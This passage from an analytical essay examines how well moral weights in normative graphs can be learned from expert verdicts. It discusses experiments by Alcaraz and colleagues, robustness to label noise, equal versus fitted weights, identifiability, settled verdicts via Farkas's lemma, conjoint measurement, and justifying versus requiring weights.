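|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3 | 94.5 | 95.4 | 94.9 |
| Multiplicative | 93.3 | 92.1 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| First mixed | 92.7 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| Second mixed | 93.0 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 94.6 |

In every column, the formula that had generated the verdicts scored lowest, though the researchers had expected it to score highest. The reported spread around these averages ranges from 2.3 to 4.7 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, gaps of less than about two points could be due to chance, and most gaps in the table are that small. The first column has a larger gap, with the additive formula scoring 90.3 on its own verdicts and the other three scoring around 93.

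This is odd, because with the right formula the deleted weights would get every case right, and no other formula is guaranteed to allow a perfect score. The five to ten points missing on the diagonal must therefore come from the fitting, which used too few cases or too short a search.

Alcaraz and colleagues conclude that the additive formula may be a poor choice for moral learning and that the other three work about equally well. The table only weakly supports the first conclusion. The additive formula did as well as any of the others when fitted to the verdicts they had generated. The verdicts generated by the additive formula were harder to predict. The four formulas averaged 92.3 per cent on those, compared with 93.9 on the multiplicative verdicts and about 95 on the two mixed sets.

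In the cake example, changing the formula while keeping the weights fixed could reverse the verdict. Here the choice of formula has little effect on the predictions because the computer fits new weights for each formula, and these can make up for most of the difference. Suppose the additive formula is correct, the theft weighs 3 and the regret weighs 1, so the regretted theft weighs 3 − 1 = 2. Someone who fits the multiplicative formula to the same verdicts can also get 2 by giving the regret a weight of 0.5, since 3 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 2. The predictions can therefore still be right when the formula is wrong, but the regret now has half its true weight.

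### Why random errors did so little harm

Real verdicts contain mistakes, and experts contradict each other and themselves, so in the third experiment Alcaraz and colleagues corrupted some of the training verdicts. Each training case had a 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent chance of having its set of permitted options replaced by a random set. The held-out verdicts stayed correct. The next table gives the results, along with each formula's score on its own uncorrupted verdicts and its score in the fourth experiment, where every weight was fixed at 2.5 and the computer learned nothing.

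| Formula | No errors | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3 | 91.1 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 62.0 |
| Multiplicative | 92.1 | 93.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 | 92.6 | 69.1 |
| First mixed | 94.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 72.6 |
| Second mixed | 94.6 | 94.3 | 93.0 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 72.5 |

The researchers had predicted a rapid drop as the errors increased, but they found hardly any. They guessed that the structure of the graph was responsible, and designed the fourth experiment to measure its contribution. Structure can't be the whole explanation, though. With 40 per cent of the training verdicts replaced, the fitted weights still beat equal weights by 22 to 29 points, about the same margin as with clean data. The computer was evidently still learning the weights from the training verdicts despite the errors.

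The scoring method explains how. Five options can form 31 different sets of permitted options, leaving out the empty one. Suppose that a replacement verdict is equally likely to be any of the 31. In each case a candidate gives exactly one set as its answer, so it has a 1 in 31 chance of matching the replacement, however good or bad its weights are. Let *a* be the share of correct training verdicts that the candidate reproduces, and *q* the share of verdicts replaced. The share of the spoiled verdicts that it can expect to match is

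(1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* ÷ 31

The second term is the same for every candidate, and the first rises with *a* as long as *q* is less than 1. A candidate that matches more of the correct verdicts therefore has a higher expected score on the spoiled ones too. With 40 per cent of the verdicts replaced, a candidate that would have matched 95 per cent of the clean verdicts will match about 58 per cent on average, and one that would have matched 70 per cent will match about 43 per cent. The lead shrinks from 25 points to 15, but the order, which is mostly what the algorithm uses, stays the same.

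With only 200 cases, luck can still reverse the order of two candidates. This is likely only if they were close, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. The result also depends on how the random sets were drawn. If the program drew large sets more often, for instance, candidates that produce many ties would gain a small advantage.

Manwani and Sastry give a general proof that, with two possible labels, exact-match scoring tolerates random errors as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The limit is higher with more labels. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) puts it at (*k* − 1) ÷ *k* for *k* labels, or almost 97 per cent for 31 possible verdicts. The theorem requires a symmetric scoring rule, which Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère explain in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) as one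 where a candidate's penalties, summed over all the labels a case could have had, always come to the same total. Exact-match scoring meets this condition because any answer matches one of the 31 possible verdicts and misses the other 30.

Logistic regression doesn't meet this requirement, because its penalty for a wrong verdict grows with the gap between the totals. If someone recorded by mistake that Maria must go to dinner and leave the child to drown, exact-match scoring would count one failure, but logistic regression would assign a very large penalty and shift weight towards promises to reduce it.

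Manwani and Sastry measured the difference on a standard dataset of iris flowers, training several methods to tell one species from two others. With no errors in the training labels, logistic regression classified 98.7 per cent of the flowers correctly, and a method that minimised exact-match errors classified 97.5 per cent correctly. When they flipped 30 per cent of the training labels at random, logistic regression's accuracy fell to 90.1 per cent, while the exact-match method's fell only to 97.1 per cent. The accuracy of support vector machines, another common method, fell from 98.7 to 83.7 per cent.

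Exact-match scoring is therefore a good choice when errors are frequent and random. Alcaraz and colleagues also take the third experiment to suggest that their algorithm is fit for real-world data, but this doesn't follow, because people's moral mistakes are rarely random. Errors that depend on the content of the case, such as a habit of favouring relatives, can shift the weights in one direction. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reports that classifiers generally withstand uniform errors up to a tipping point, but that the pattern of the errors matters as well as their number.

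### How far equal weights go

The equal-weights scores in the last column are averages over 1,000 runs. A program that picked one of the five options at random would be right at most a fifth of the time, so the graph alone raises accuracy by at least 40 percentage points.

Alcaraz and colleagues conclude that good weights account for only about 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy. That is roughly the gap between the equal-weights score and a perfect one, which is 27 to 38 points, but the fitted weights didn't reach a perfect score. According to the table, fitting added 28.3 points for the additive formula, 23.0 for the multiplicative and 22.1 for each of the mixed ones. These figures assume that the graphs in the fourth experiment, whose size the researchers don't give, were comparable to the others.

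They also infer that the weights matter less than one might have thought, but this depends on what one counts. The first mixed formula got 27.4 per cent of cases wrong with equal weights and 5.3 per cent wrong with fitted weights, so fitting removed about four out of every five errors. For the additive and multiplicative formulas, it removed about three out of four.

Psychologists have known for decades that equal weights can do well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared "proper" models, whose weights are fitted statistically to the data, with "improper" ones, whose weights are equal, intuitive or even random. In one study, a proper model used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the previous college to predict how teachers would later rate graduate students at the University of Oregon. Its predictions for students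 it had not been fitted to had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.48 for equal weights and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings.

Equal weights also did better than fitted ones in two studies that predicted students' grades, by 0.60 to 0.57. They did worse, by 0.34 to 0.46, in a study of psychiatric diagnoses that had far more cases to learn from, 861 patients for 11 test scores. Even random weights predicted fairly well if each had the right sign, so that higher test scores counted in a student's favour. Dawes thinks this is because people are good at choosing what to look at and which way it counts, but bad at combining the information. Once they have chosen well, many different weightings give nearly the same predictions.

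Dawes also describes a decision with moral stakes, the choice of a new bullet for the Denver police in 1974. The police wanted a new type, and opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. The policymakers could not agree on how much weight to give to stopping an attacker, to the risk of serious injury and to the danger to bystanders. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman proposed weighting all three equally and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on each. The city council accepted a bullet chosen this way, which had more stopping power than the current one and a lower risk of injury. Dawes adds that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet on one measure and no better on the other, so any weighting would have picked one of the eight. In some moral cases, one option has more in its favour on every count, so it wins whatever the weights are and a graph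 with equal weights will give the right verdict.

Equal weights do worst when one important reason opposes one minor reason, and these are also the cases where most people are surest of the answer. If the promise and the child's life have the same weight, for example, Maria's two options tie, and she may go to dinner. The experiments used random cases. Equal weights might do much worse than 70 per cent on real dilemmas, which usually have good reasons on both sides.

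Ties may also explain why equal weights did worst under the additive formula. An attenuator of 2.5 acting on a reason of 2.5 reduces it to exactly zero, so options will often have the same total. Under the other formulas, the reason keeps a weight of about 0.7. Exact-match scoring counts an incorrect tie as a failure, so equal weights look worse than they would on a more lenient measure. Random weights, like those Dawes tried, would break most ties and so test more fairly how well the structure does on its own. Alcaraz and colleagues tried other equal values, with similar results, but don't report testing random weights.

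By Dawes's standards, fitting should not have worked so well. He says that fitted weights need as many as 15 or 20 cases per variable before they reliably beat equal ones. Alcaraz and colleagues had 200 training cases for 50 considerations, or four per consideration. Several features of their experiments favoured fitting. The original weights ranged from 0 to 5, so treating them as equal was a serious mistake, and the graph alone determined the verdicts. In Dawes's studies, by contrast, even the best weights left most of the variation in grades or diagnoses unexplained. A verdict on five options can also supply as many as four inequalities, so each case contains more information than a single grade does. Fitted weights may not have the same advantage with real moral verdicts, especially if the experts' list of reasons is incomplete.

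One compromise between equal and fitted weights is to assume at the outset that the weights are close to one another, then adjust them to fit the data. A blog post that borrows Dawes's title, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, suggests this, though its author had not tried it. The genetic algorithm does something similar, apparently by accident, since it starts every weight at 2.5 and changes only a few at a time. This may be one reason it works with so few cases per weight. Starting the candidates at random values would test this.

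### Follow-up work and the missing comparison

Because all the graphs were random, Alcaraz and colleagues planned to study how accuracy depends on a graph's structure, for example on whether it has few modifiers or many links. In their November 2024 summary, they said they would present further empirical results in the conference talk. Streit defended his doctoral thesis in December 2024, and the University of Luxembourg put it online in February 2026. In the third part of the thesis, he turns the model into an artificial agent that learns normative information, and tests its accuracy and robustness.

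Other related work from 2026 is mainly theoretical. Knoks and Slavkovik apply the philosophy of reasons to reinforcement learning agents. In *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026) apply the weighing of reasons to discretionary decisions, such as child custody. In *Bases for Weighted Gradual Semantics and Inverse Problems in Argumentation Theory*, Libman, Oren and Yun (2026) study the similar problem of inferring the initial weights of arguments from their final strengths. Fitting weights to verdicts is harder in one respect, because a verdict shows which option won but not the final strength of any reason.

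The published experiments measure how many verdicts the fitted weights got right, but not how close those weights were to the ones the program had deleted. Synthetic data made that comparison possible, whereas nobody has a record of the true weights behind real moral verdicts. The researchers could have calculated the correlation between the two sets of weights, or counted how often the fitted weights put two reasons in the right order.

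This comparison is needed even when accuracy is high, because many different assignments of weights can reproduce the same training verdicts. Together these assignments make up the weight set, and the algorithm stops at the first one it finds. If an inspector finds that promises have a weight of 2.5 in a fitted graph, the training verdicts may have led the algorithm to that number, or the algorithm may have started with 2.5 and never changed it.

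## How far the verdicts fix the weights

If a fitted weight is wrong because the computer had too few verdicts, more verdicts would correct it. But some facts about the weights can't be determined from any number of verdicts. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies this idea to programs that learn a reward function, a numerical score for behaviour, from people's preferences. Under its definition, a model of how people form preferences is identifiable if an infinite and exhaustive set of preferences formed that way would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one.

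Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the reward functions that fit the data instead of adding assumptions until only one is left, as researchers often do. They take this approach from the economist Charles Manski. For moral weights, it means describing the whole weight set instead of the one assignment that a search happens to find. Skalse and colleagues also point out that ambiguity does no harm if every answer that fits leads to the same result in use. Ambiguity about the weights therefore matters to a machine's behaviour only if assignments that fit the known verdicts give different verdicts in some case the machine will face.

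### The missing unit

Doubling every weight in a graph that contains only reasons doubles every option's total, so the order of the totals stays the same and no verdict changes. Tucker's 100 units for the child in the burning building and 25 for the promise are therefore equivalent to 4 and 1. At most, the verdicts can fix the ratios between weights. Measures of physical quantities such as length can be rescaled in the same way. Narens and Luce (1986) explain that any two measures of such a quantity differ only by a positive factor, so the measure is unique once a unit is chosen. Such a measure is called a ratio scale.

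Whether modifiers have to be rescaled along with reasons depends on the formula. Under the multiplicative and mixed formulas, a regret of weight 2 divides the weight of the theft by three whatever unit the reasons are measured in, so one can double the weights of the reasons and leave the modifiers alone without changing the verdicts. Under the additive formula, the regret subtracts a fixed amount, so its weight has to be doubled too.

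In the cake example, doubling the five reasons without also doubling the regret changes the verdict. When the promise holds and the niece regrets the theft, eating and giving both score 4. The doubling raises the score for eating to 8. If the regret stays at 2, the additive formula reduces the theft's weight from 6 to 4, so giving scores 6 + 4 − 4 = 6 and the man has to eat the cake. If the regret also doubles to 4, the theft weighs 2 and both options score 8, so they tie again.

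### Three assignments that fit the same verdicts

The missing unit is harmless, because it never affects a verdict. A small example shows a gap that does. Let *h* be the weight of preventing a certain harm, *p* the weight of a promise and *e* the weight of a pleasure. An expert gives three verdicts:

- The agent must prevent the harm, even if this means breaking the promise: *h* > *p*.
- The agent must keep the promise, even if this means missing the pleasure: *p* > *e*.
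- The agent must prevent the harm, even at the cost of both: *h* > *p* + *e*.

The weights (4, 2, 1), (100, 2, 1) and (4, 2.9, 1), each in the order harm, promise, pleasure, all fit the three verdicts. Suppose that preventing the harm would mean breaking two promises, each of weight *p*.

| Weights (*h*, *p*, *e*) | Preventing the harm | Keeping two promises | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 4 | Both permitted |
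| 100, 2, 1 | 100 | 4 | Preventing the harm required |
| 4, 2.9, 1 | 4 | 5.8 | Preventing the harm forbidden |

A machine that had learned from these verdicts could reach any verdict in the new case, depending on where its search stopped. Further cases of the same kind would not help distinguish the three assignments. If no case ever contains more than one harm, one promise and one pleasure, all three give the same verdict in every possible case, because the harm always outweighs the other two together and the promise outweighs the pleasure. The differences between them matter only when someone uses the weights in other kinds of case.

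Each assignment of the three weights is a point in space, and each verdict excludes the points on one side of a plane through the origin. The remaining points make up the weight set, which is a cone with its tip at the origin, in this case an infinite three-sided pyramid. If two assignments fit the verdicts, so does their average, because adding two true inequalities of the same form gives another.

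Strict verdicts, in which one option wins outright, never fix a ratio exactly. In any assignment of weights that fits them, each winning option leads by some margin, so a small enough change in the weights reverses no verdict. Only a tie gives an equation. If two pleasures exactly balanced the promise and two promises exactly balanced the harm, the weights of harm, promise and pleasure would have to be in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. In general, fixing all the ratios among *n* weights takes *n* − 1 independent ties. But an expert who says that both options are permitted may not mean that their totals are exactly equal, and treating that verdict as an equation could make the weights look far more precise than they are.

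In *Coordinate-free utility theory*, Aryal (2025) proposes measuring how much remains unknown about someone's values by the solid angle of such a cone, which is roughly how wide it opens. A simpler measure expresses each weight as a share of the total. Ranking the harm above the promise and the promise above the pleasure leaves one sixth of all the ways to divide the total, since three weights have six possible rankings. The third verdict reduces this to one eighth. Within that eighth, two thirds of the divisions require the agent to prevent the harm even if that means breaking two promises, and one third forbid it. These fractions are not probabilities, because nobody has a reason to think that every division is equally likely.

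An inspector would learn more from the range of each ratio than from one fitted number. In this example, the pleasure weighs less than half as much as the harm. The promise weighs more than the pleasure and less than the harm, but it could be very close to either. The pleasure might weigh nothing, since (4, 2, 0) also fits, so the three verdicts, two of which involve the pleasure, do not establish that it is a reason.

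### Considerations that the cases never separate

In the cake example, the niece's hunger weighs 3 and her pleasure 2. If every training case includes both reasons or neither, the computer can learn only that they weigh 5 together. It might assign 5 to the hunger and zero to the pleasure, or the reverse. Held-out cases with the same pattern would not expose the mistake, but a case in which the niece has just had lunch and would still enjoy the cake would. If two reasons always occur together but favour opposite options in a two-option choice, the computer can learn only the difference between their weights.

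The verdicts can also fail to separate a reason's weight from the effect of a modifier. If every theft in the training cases is regretted, the verdicts depend only on the theft's final weight. Under the multiplicative formula, a theft of 3 with a regret of 2 has a final weight of 1, and so does a theft of 2 with a regret of 1, or a theft of 1 with a regret that has no effect. To separate the two, the expert needs to judge some cases of theft without regret. And if the mother releases the man from his promise in every case, no verdict depends on the promise's weight.

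If a reason wins in every case, the cases set a lower bound on its weight but no upper bound. Suppose that a hospital's training cases put a patient's life against up to 20 lesser reasons, each weighing at most 5, and that the life always wins. Assigning life a weight of 101 reproduces all the verdicts, but so does a rule that gives life absolute priority. Their verdicts differ only when the lesser reasons add up to more than 101. For example, 21 reasons of weight 5 add up to 105.

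Alcaraz and colleagues restrict weights to the range from 0 to 5, which changes the form of this ambiguity but doesn't remove it. The life can weigh at most 5, so if it outweighs 20 lesser reasons together, those reasons must average less than 0.25 each. The search therefore has to make the lesser reasons small instead of making the life large. A reader of the fitted weights would see a definite exchange rate between a life and a convenience, although the expert may have rejected any such rate.

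A single case in which enough lesser reasons outweighed the life would rule out absolute priority, but no number of cases that the life wins could do so. Theories of measurement usually exclude absolute priority by assuming the Archimedean condition, under which any quantity, however small, will exceed any other if added to itself often enough. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to measuring preferences that depend on several criteria, illustrates a related worry with a firm choosing investments. One strong assumption, which simplifies the mathematics, implies that some level of profit would make entering the cocaine market exactly as good as an ordinary investment in software, though weaker assumptions avoid this. A designer who gives every moral reason a finite weight and adds the weights makes a similar commitment, because enough small reasons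 will then outweigh any large one.

Verdicts fix the weights of undercutters least of all, because any final weight above zero has the same effect. The additive formula allows an exception, since it lets an attenuator reduce an undercutter's weight to zero. Suppose that the mother released the man grudgingly, and that her reluctance attenuates the release. If the release weighs *u* and the reluctance weighs *g*, the release has no effect when *u* ≤ *g*, so a verdict on whether the promise still binds would show whether *u* ≤ *g* or *u* > *g*. Either inequality compares the release only with its own modifier, not with any reason, so multiplying both *u* and *g* by ten would change no verdict, even if every other weight stayed the same. Under the other three formulas an attenuator can't reduce a weight to zero, so the promise lapses however reluctant the mother was.

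### Settled cases

Despite these gaps, the verdicts determine the answer in many new cases. Suppose that preventing the harm would mean giving up two pleasures. The expert has never judged this case, but *h* > *p* + *e* and *p* > *e*, so *h* > *e* + *e*. Under every assignment in the weight set, the agent must prevent the harm. A case is settled when every assignment gives the same verdict in this way. Adding a third pleasure would make the case unsettled. The weights (2.2, 1.1, 1) and (4, 2, 1) both fit the expert's verdicts, but three pleasures outweigh the harm by 3 to 2.2 under the first, while the harm outweighs them by 4 to 3 under the second.

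The general test needs one piece of notation. For a choice between two options, list how many times each reason counts for the first option, and subtract the number of times it counts for the second. The result is the difference vector of the case. In the order harm, promise, pleasure, the expert's three verdicts have the vectors

**a**₁ = (1, −1, 0), **a**₂ = (0, 1, −1), **a**₃ = (1, −1, −1)

and the case with two pleasures has the vector **b** = (1, 0, −2), which is **a**₂ + **a**₃.

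Farkas's lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities from 1902, turns this observation into a test. Write each observed vector so that the winning option comes first, and suppose that at least one assignment of weights fits all the verdicts. Let **u**₁ = (1, 0, 0), **u**₂ = (0, 1, 0) and **u**₃ = (0, 0, 1) express the fact that no weight is negative. The first option in a new case scores at least as high as the second, under every assignment in the weight set, exactly when

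**b** = λ₁**a**₁ + λ₂**a**₂ + λ₃**a**₃ + μ₁**u**₁ + μ₂**u**₂ + μ₃**u**₃

for some numbers λ and μ, none of them negative. If the sum can include at least one observed verdict with a positive λ, the first option is required. Otherwise a tie remains possible. A pleasure with nothing against it has the vector (0, 0, 1), which is simply **u**₃. Since the pleasure may weigh zero, the expert's verdicts leave open whether the agent must take it or is merely permitted to.

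Linear programming can carry out this test. It will find either a suitable set of λs and μs or an assignment of weights that fits all the training verdicts and does not favour the first option. If the expert reported an exact tie in a case, the λ for that case may also be negative, because an equation can be reversed.

Aryal proves a similar result for preferences in general. With finitely many alternatives, the step from *x* to *y* lies in the cone of observed steps exactly when every utility function that fits a person's preferences ranks *y* at least as high as *x*. *Building a Set of Additive Value Functions Representing a Reference Preorder* applies the same idea in a method that constructs all the additive value functions compatible with someone's judgements and distinguishes their necessary consequences from their merely possible ones. A settled verdict is a necessary consequence in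 this sense.

With three or more options, comparing them two at a time can miss settled verdicts. Suppose an agent could prevent two harms, keep five promises, or prevent one harm and keep two promises. The totals are 2*h*, 5*p* and *h* + 2*p*. If *h* is greater than 2*p*, the first option beats the third. If not, the third totals at most 4*p*, so the second beats it. The third option is therefore forbidden under every assignment in the weight set, although no single option beats it under every assignment. A computer can detect this by searching for weights that permit the third option and finding none.

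Settled verdicts also come with an explanation. In *Comparing Options with Argument Schemes Powered by Cancellation*, Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues justify each conclusion by combining comparisons and cancelling whatever appears on both sides. In our example, preventing the harm outweighs the promise and a pleasure together, and the promise outweighs a pleasure. When these comparisons are combined, the promise cancels, so preventing the harm outweighs the two pleasures. The expert could check this argument without seeing any weights and, if it looked wrong, would know which earlier verdicts to reconsider.

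A machine could act where the verdict is settled and refer other cases to a person. Alcaraz and colleagues' algorithm can't do this as it stands, because it returns a single assignment of weights, which yields a verdict in every case. High accuracy on held-out cases doesn't show which of its verdicts the training verdicts support.

The lemma doesn't apply directly to most of the formulas, because modifiers make them nonlinear. It does apply if the designer gives a regretted theft its own weight, as described earlier, and adds the condition that this weight is no greater than that of an unregretted theft. This allows more assignments of weights than the formula does, so any case that passes the test is settled, but the formula would also settle some cases that fail the test.

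A settled result can still be incorrect, because it depends on the graph, the assumption that weights add up, and the training verdicts. The training verdicts may even contradict one another without anyone noticing. Suppose an expert judges that the harm outweighs a promise and a pleasure, that two promises outweigh the harm and a pleasure, and that two pleasures outweigh a promise. For any two of these verdicts, some weights fit both, but no weights fit all three. Adding the three inequalities puts one harm, two promises and two pleasures on each side, so the same total would have to be greater than itself. In 1964 the logician Dana Scott studied when a complete ranking of finitely many options has an additive representation. As Bouyssou and Pirlot explain, such a representation exists exactly when no collection of comparisons, however large, cancels out into a contradiction like this one.

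### What a judge's mistakes hide and reveal

So far the expert has made no random errors. The logistic formula in the previous section allows for such errors, but it didn't mention how erratic the judge is. If *s* is the level of noise, and *E* and *G* are the totals for the two options, the probability of a verdict for the first option is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*E* − *G*) ÷ *s*))

Doubling all the weights and the noise level *s* leaves every probability the same, so the data fix only the weights divided by *s*. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, make the same point using a scale factor that rises as the noise falls. A logit model estimates the product of this factor and the weights, and can't separate the two.

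Suppose two experts both have the weights (4, 2, 1), but the first has a noise level of 1 and the second has a noise level of 2. Logistic regression will give (4, 2, 1) for the first and (2, 1, 0.5) for the second. The second expert's fitted weights are half as large because of the extra noise, even though both experts care equally about preventing harm. The ratios between the weights are the same for both experts, and only these ratios can be compared.

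The transport researchers Hess and Rose criticise attempts to use choices alone to separate differences in what people value from differences in how erratically they choose. Differences in this noise raise or lower all of a person's fitted weights together, so the weights will be correlated across people. But the weights will also be correlated if people who care more about one thing tend to care more about another. Hess and Rose argue that models designed to separate the two sometimes fit better only because they allow more flexible distributions. Their criticism doesn't apply to work that ties the noise to something measurable about the person or the choice, such as Swait and Louviere's in 1993. With moral judgements, one such measure could be the length of each case description, although a longer description could change what people think matters as well as how carefully they judge.

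Noise can also reveal something that perfect verdicts would hide. An infallible judge prefers the harm to the promise every time, whether the gap is large or small. A judge who follows the logistic formula makes more mistakes when the totals are close, so the frequency of the mistakes shows the size of the gap. With weights of (4, 2, 1) and a noise level of 1, the judge will favour the harm over the promise 88 per cent of the time, the promise over the pleasure 73 per cent of the time, and the harm over the other two together 73 per cent of the time. These percentages correspond to gaps of 2, 1 and 1:

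*h* − *p* = 2, *p* − *e* = 1, *h* − *p* − *e* = 1

Subtracting the third equation from the first gives *e* = 1, and the others then give *p* = 2 and *h* = 4. The same three comparisons now fix every ratio between the weights, although they left many ratios possible when the verdicts were certain. Skalse and colleagues prove a result of this kind for reward functions. In their terms, perfect comparisons provide only ordinal information, while noisy ones can provide cardinal information.

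They add that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. The expert would have to judge each comparison many times, without remembering the earlier answers. A small mistake about the form of the noise may not matter much: if the errors followed a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, the percentages above would imply ratios of about 4.2 : 2.1 : 1. A large mistake would matter much more. In Alcaraz and colleagues' third experiment, for example, every training verdict had the same chance of being replaced, however close the options were. The frequency of such errors doesn't depend on the gaps between options, so it can't be used to estimate the weights.

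### What richer cases would fix

Measurement theory studies when comparisons are enough to measure something that no instrument registers, as psychologists and economists have long had to do. Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate the problem with five rods on a desert island that has no ruler. One can lay rods side by side to see which is longer, and place some of them end to end. Bouyssou and Pirlot list a set of comparisons that fits both the lengths (14, 15, 20, 21, 28) and the lengths (14, 16, 17, 18, 29). The second and third rods together are exactly as long as the first and fourth on the first assignment, but longer on the second. The example of the harm and the two promises raises the same difficulty.

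Identical copies make it possible to measure length using only comparisons. Suppose a rod is longer than seven copies of a standard rod and shorter than eight, so its length is between 7 and 8 standard rod lengths. Two copies of the rod, placed end to end, may be longer than 15 standard rods and shorter than 16, which puts the rod's length between 7.5 and 8. More copies narrow the range as far as one likes, so unlimited copies determine the ratio of the two lengths, although no finite number of strict comparisons does.

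Ross's case of the two beneficiaries already provides a scale for measuring weights, since he assumes that good comes in equal units. The verdicts discussed earlier put the weight of the promise as such between 1 and 500 of these units. If the agent must also break the promise when B would gain 1,250 units instead of A's 1,000, the weight is below 250. The harm, the promise and the pleasure have no such scale unless a case includes copies of them, as the case with two promises does. A verdict on that case would exclude at least one of the rival assignments of weights.

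Copies of a moral reason are less reliable for measuring weight than copies of a rod are for measuring length. Two rods placed end to end are as long as the sum of their lengths, but in Tucker's example, benefits to Bert and Ernie worth 10 each are worth only 18 together. If a second promise counts for less than the first, two promises don't have twice the weight of one, so measuring weight with copies assumes an answer to the moral question of how much each additional reason counts.

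In 1964, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a way to measure without adding copies, known as conjoint measurement. The economist Gérard Debreu had proposed a similar theory in 1960. It needs options that vary along at least two dimensions, with levels that one can adjust finely. Suppose the dimensions are how solemn a promise is and how severe an injury is, and the agent can both keep a promise and prevent an injury. The method then works as follows:

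1. Take the step from a casual promise to a solemn one as the unit.
2. Find an injury such that preventing it and keeping the casual promise is exactly as weighty as preventing a bruise and keeping the solemn promise. If the injury is a sprain, the step from a bruise to a sprain is also worth one unit.
3. Find a worse injury that balances the sprain in the same way, so that it is worth two units more than a bruise, and continue.
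4. Use the step from a bruise to a sprain to measure other promises, then repeat with smaller steps for more precision.

If such levels always exist and the judgements are consistent, the values are unique except for a common unit and a starting point for each dimension. In a normative graph, an absent reason weighs zero, which fixes the starting points and leaves only the unit to choose.

The theory also requires independence, meaning that whatever two options have in common must not affect how they compare. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that a diner's preference for red wine with beef and white wine with fish violates this requirement. Any modifier violates it too. The niece's regret, for example, may be a fact about both options, yet it affects how they compare. Someone who accepts holism could still use conjoint measurement, but would have to hold the modifiers fixed while measuring the reasons,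 then repeat the measurement to find out what each modifier does.

Each fact in Alcaraz and colleagues' graphs is either present or absent, so the graphs lack the intermediate levels and exact balance that the method needs. Bouyssou and Pirlot show that in such a domain even a complete ranking may not fix the values. Their example has six options, each combining one of three levels on the first dimension with one of two levels on the second. After all six are ranked, the middle level of the first dimension can still have a value of either 1 or 2, with every other value unchanged. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when a finite set of options does fix the values up to a common scale. Strict comparisons always leave some room to vary the values, so this can happen only if some options are exactly equal.

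A designer could enrich the cases by grading the facts, for instance by recording how badly a friend would take a broken promise. This would also remove the common confusion of asking whether one dimension is more important than another. Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that the question makes no sense, because the answer depends on the size of the step considered on each dimension. Promises, for example, have no single weight, since a solemn promise may outweigh a bruise but a casual one will not outweigh a broken leg.

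The full procedure is hard for the judge. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, decision analysts seldom use it. The judge must say when two options are exactly equal, which people do less confidently than saying that one is better, and must consider invented options, which are harder to imagine than real ones. Each answer also becomes part of the next question, so an early error affects many of the later values. If the judge sets the sprain slightly too high in step 2, every injury measured from it will be wrong as well.

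## Why permissions call for a second kind of weight

In the normative graph, two options are both permitted only if their totals are exactly equal. Ordinary permissions don't behave like exact ties. Suppose a passer-by can either save a child from a burning building and be severely burned, or stand by. Most people think both are permitted, because heroism isn't required. If avoiding the burns weighs *b* and the child's life weighs *c*, both options are permitted in the graph only when *b* = *c*.

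The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how stable permissions are by supposing that the child is holding a small dog, so that the same rescue saves both. The rescue now has more in its favour, but the passer-by still doesn't have to go in. If the dog weighs *d*, then *b* = *c* + *d*. Since *b* = *c* in the original case, *d* = 0 and the dog counts for nothing. Yet if the passer-by had already reached the child and could bring out the dog at no extra risk, leaving it behind would be wrong, which requires *d* > 0. If each reason has only one weight, no weights fit all three verdicts. A computer searching for such weights would have to treat one of the verdicts as a mistake, even if the person who gave them made none.

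Permissions are also too common to all be ties between reasons. Someone reading at home may usually keep reading, do the dishes, exercise or give money to charity, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the reasons for all four weighed exactly the same.

### Justifying weight and requiring weight

Josh Gert argued in *Requiring and justifying* (2003) that a reason has both a justifying weight, which is its power to make an option permitted, and a separate requiring weight, which is its power to make the alternatives forbidden. Gert was writing about rational action, and moral philosophers have since adapted the idea. According to a review of his 2004 book *Brute Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a justification can grow arbitrarily strong without becoming a requirement.

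Write *J*(*x*) for the total justifying weight of the reasons for option *x*, and *R*(*x*) for their total requiring weight. The new rule is that *x* is permitted when, for every alternative *y*,

*J*(*x*) ≥ *R*(*y*)

If every reason's two weights are equal, the rule reduces to the old one.

Suppose the burns have a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5, and the child's life has 100 of each. Standing by is permitted because the burns' justifying weight of 500 is at least the child's requiring weight of 100. The rescue is permitted because the child's justifying weight of 100 is at least the burns' requiring weight of 5. If the rescue also saves a dog whose life has 3 of each weight, its total rises to 103 of each, which changes neither verdict. Saving only the child is still forbidden when saving the dog too would cause no additional burns, because the child's justifying weight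 of 100 is less than the requiring weight of 103 for saving both.

The numbers also limit the permission. With six children in the building, the rescue has a requiring weight of 600, so the passer-by must go in. Saving a hat worth 3 could not justify going in, because the burns have a requiring weight of 5. Tucker argues in *Parity, Moral Options, and the Weights of Reasons* (2022) that self-interest needs a little requiring weight, because otherwise people could permissibly traumatise themselves to give someone else a trivial benefit.

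### What the second weight costs a learner

The five reasons in the cake example now need ten weights. If every consideration in Alcaraz and colleagues' 50-item graphs were a reason with two weights, the number of training cases per unknown would fall from four to two.

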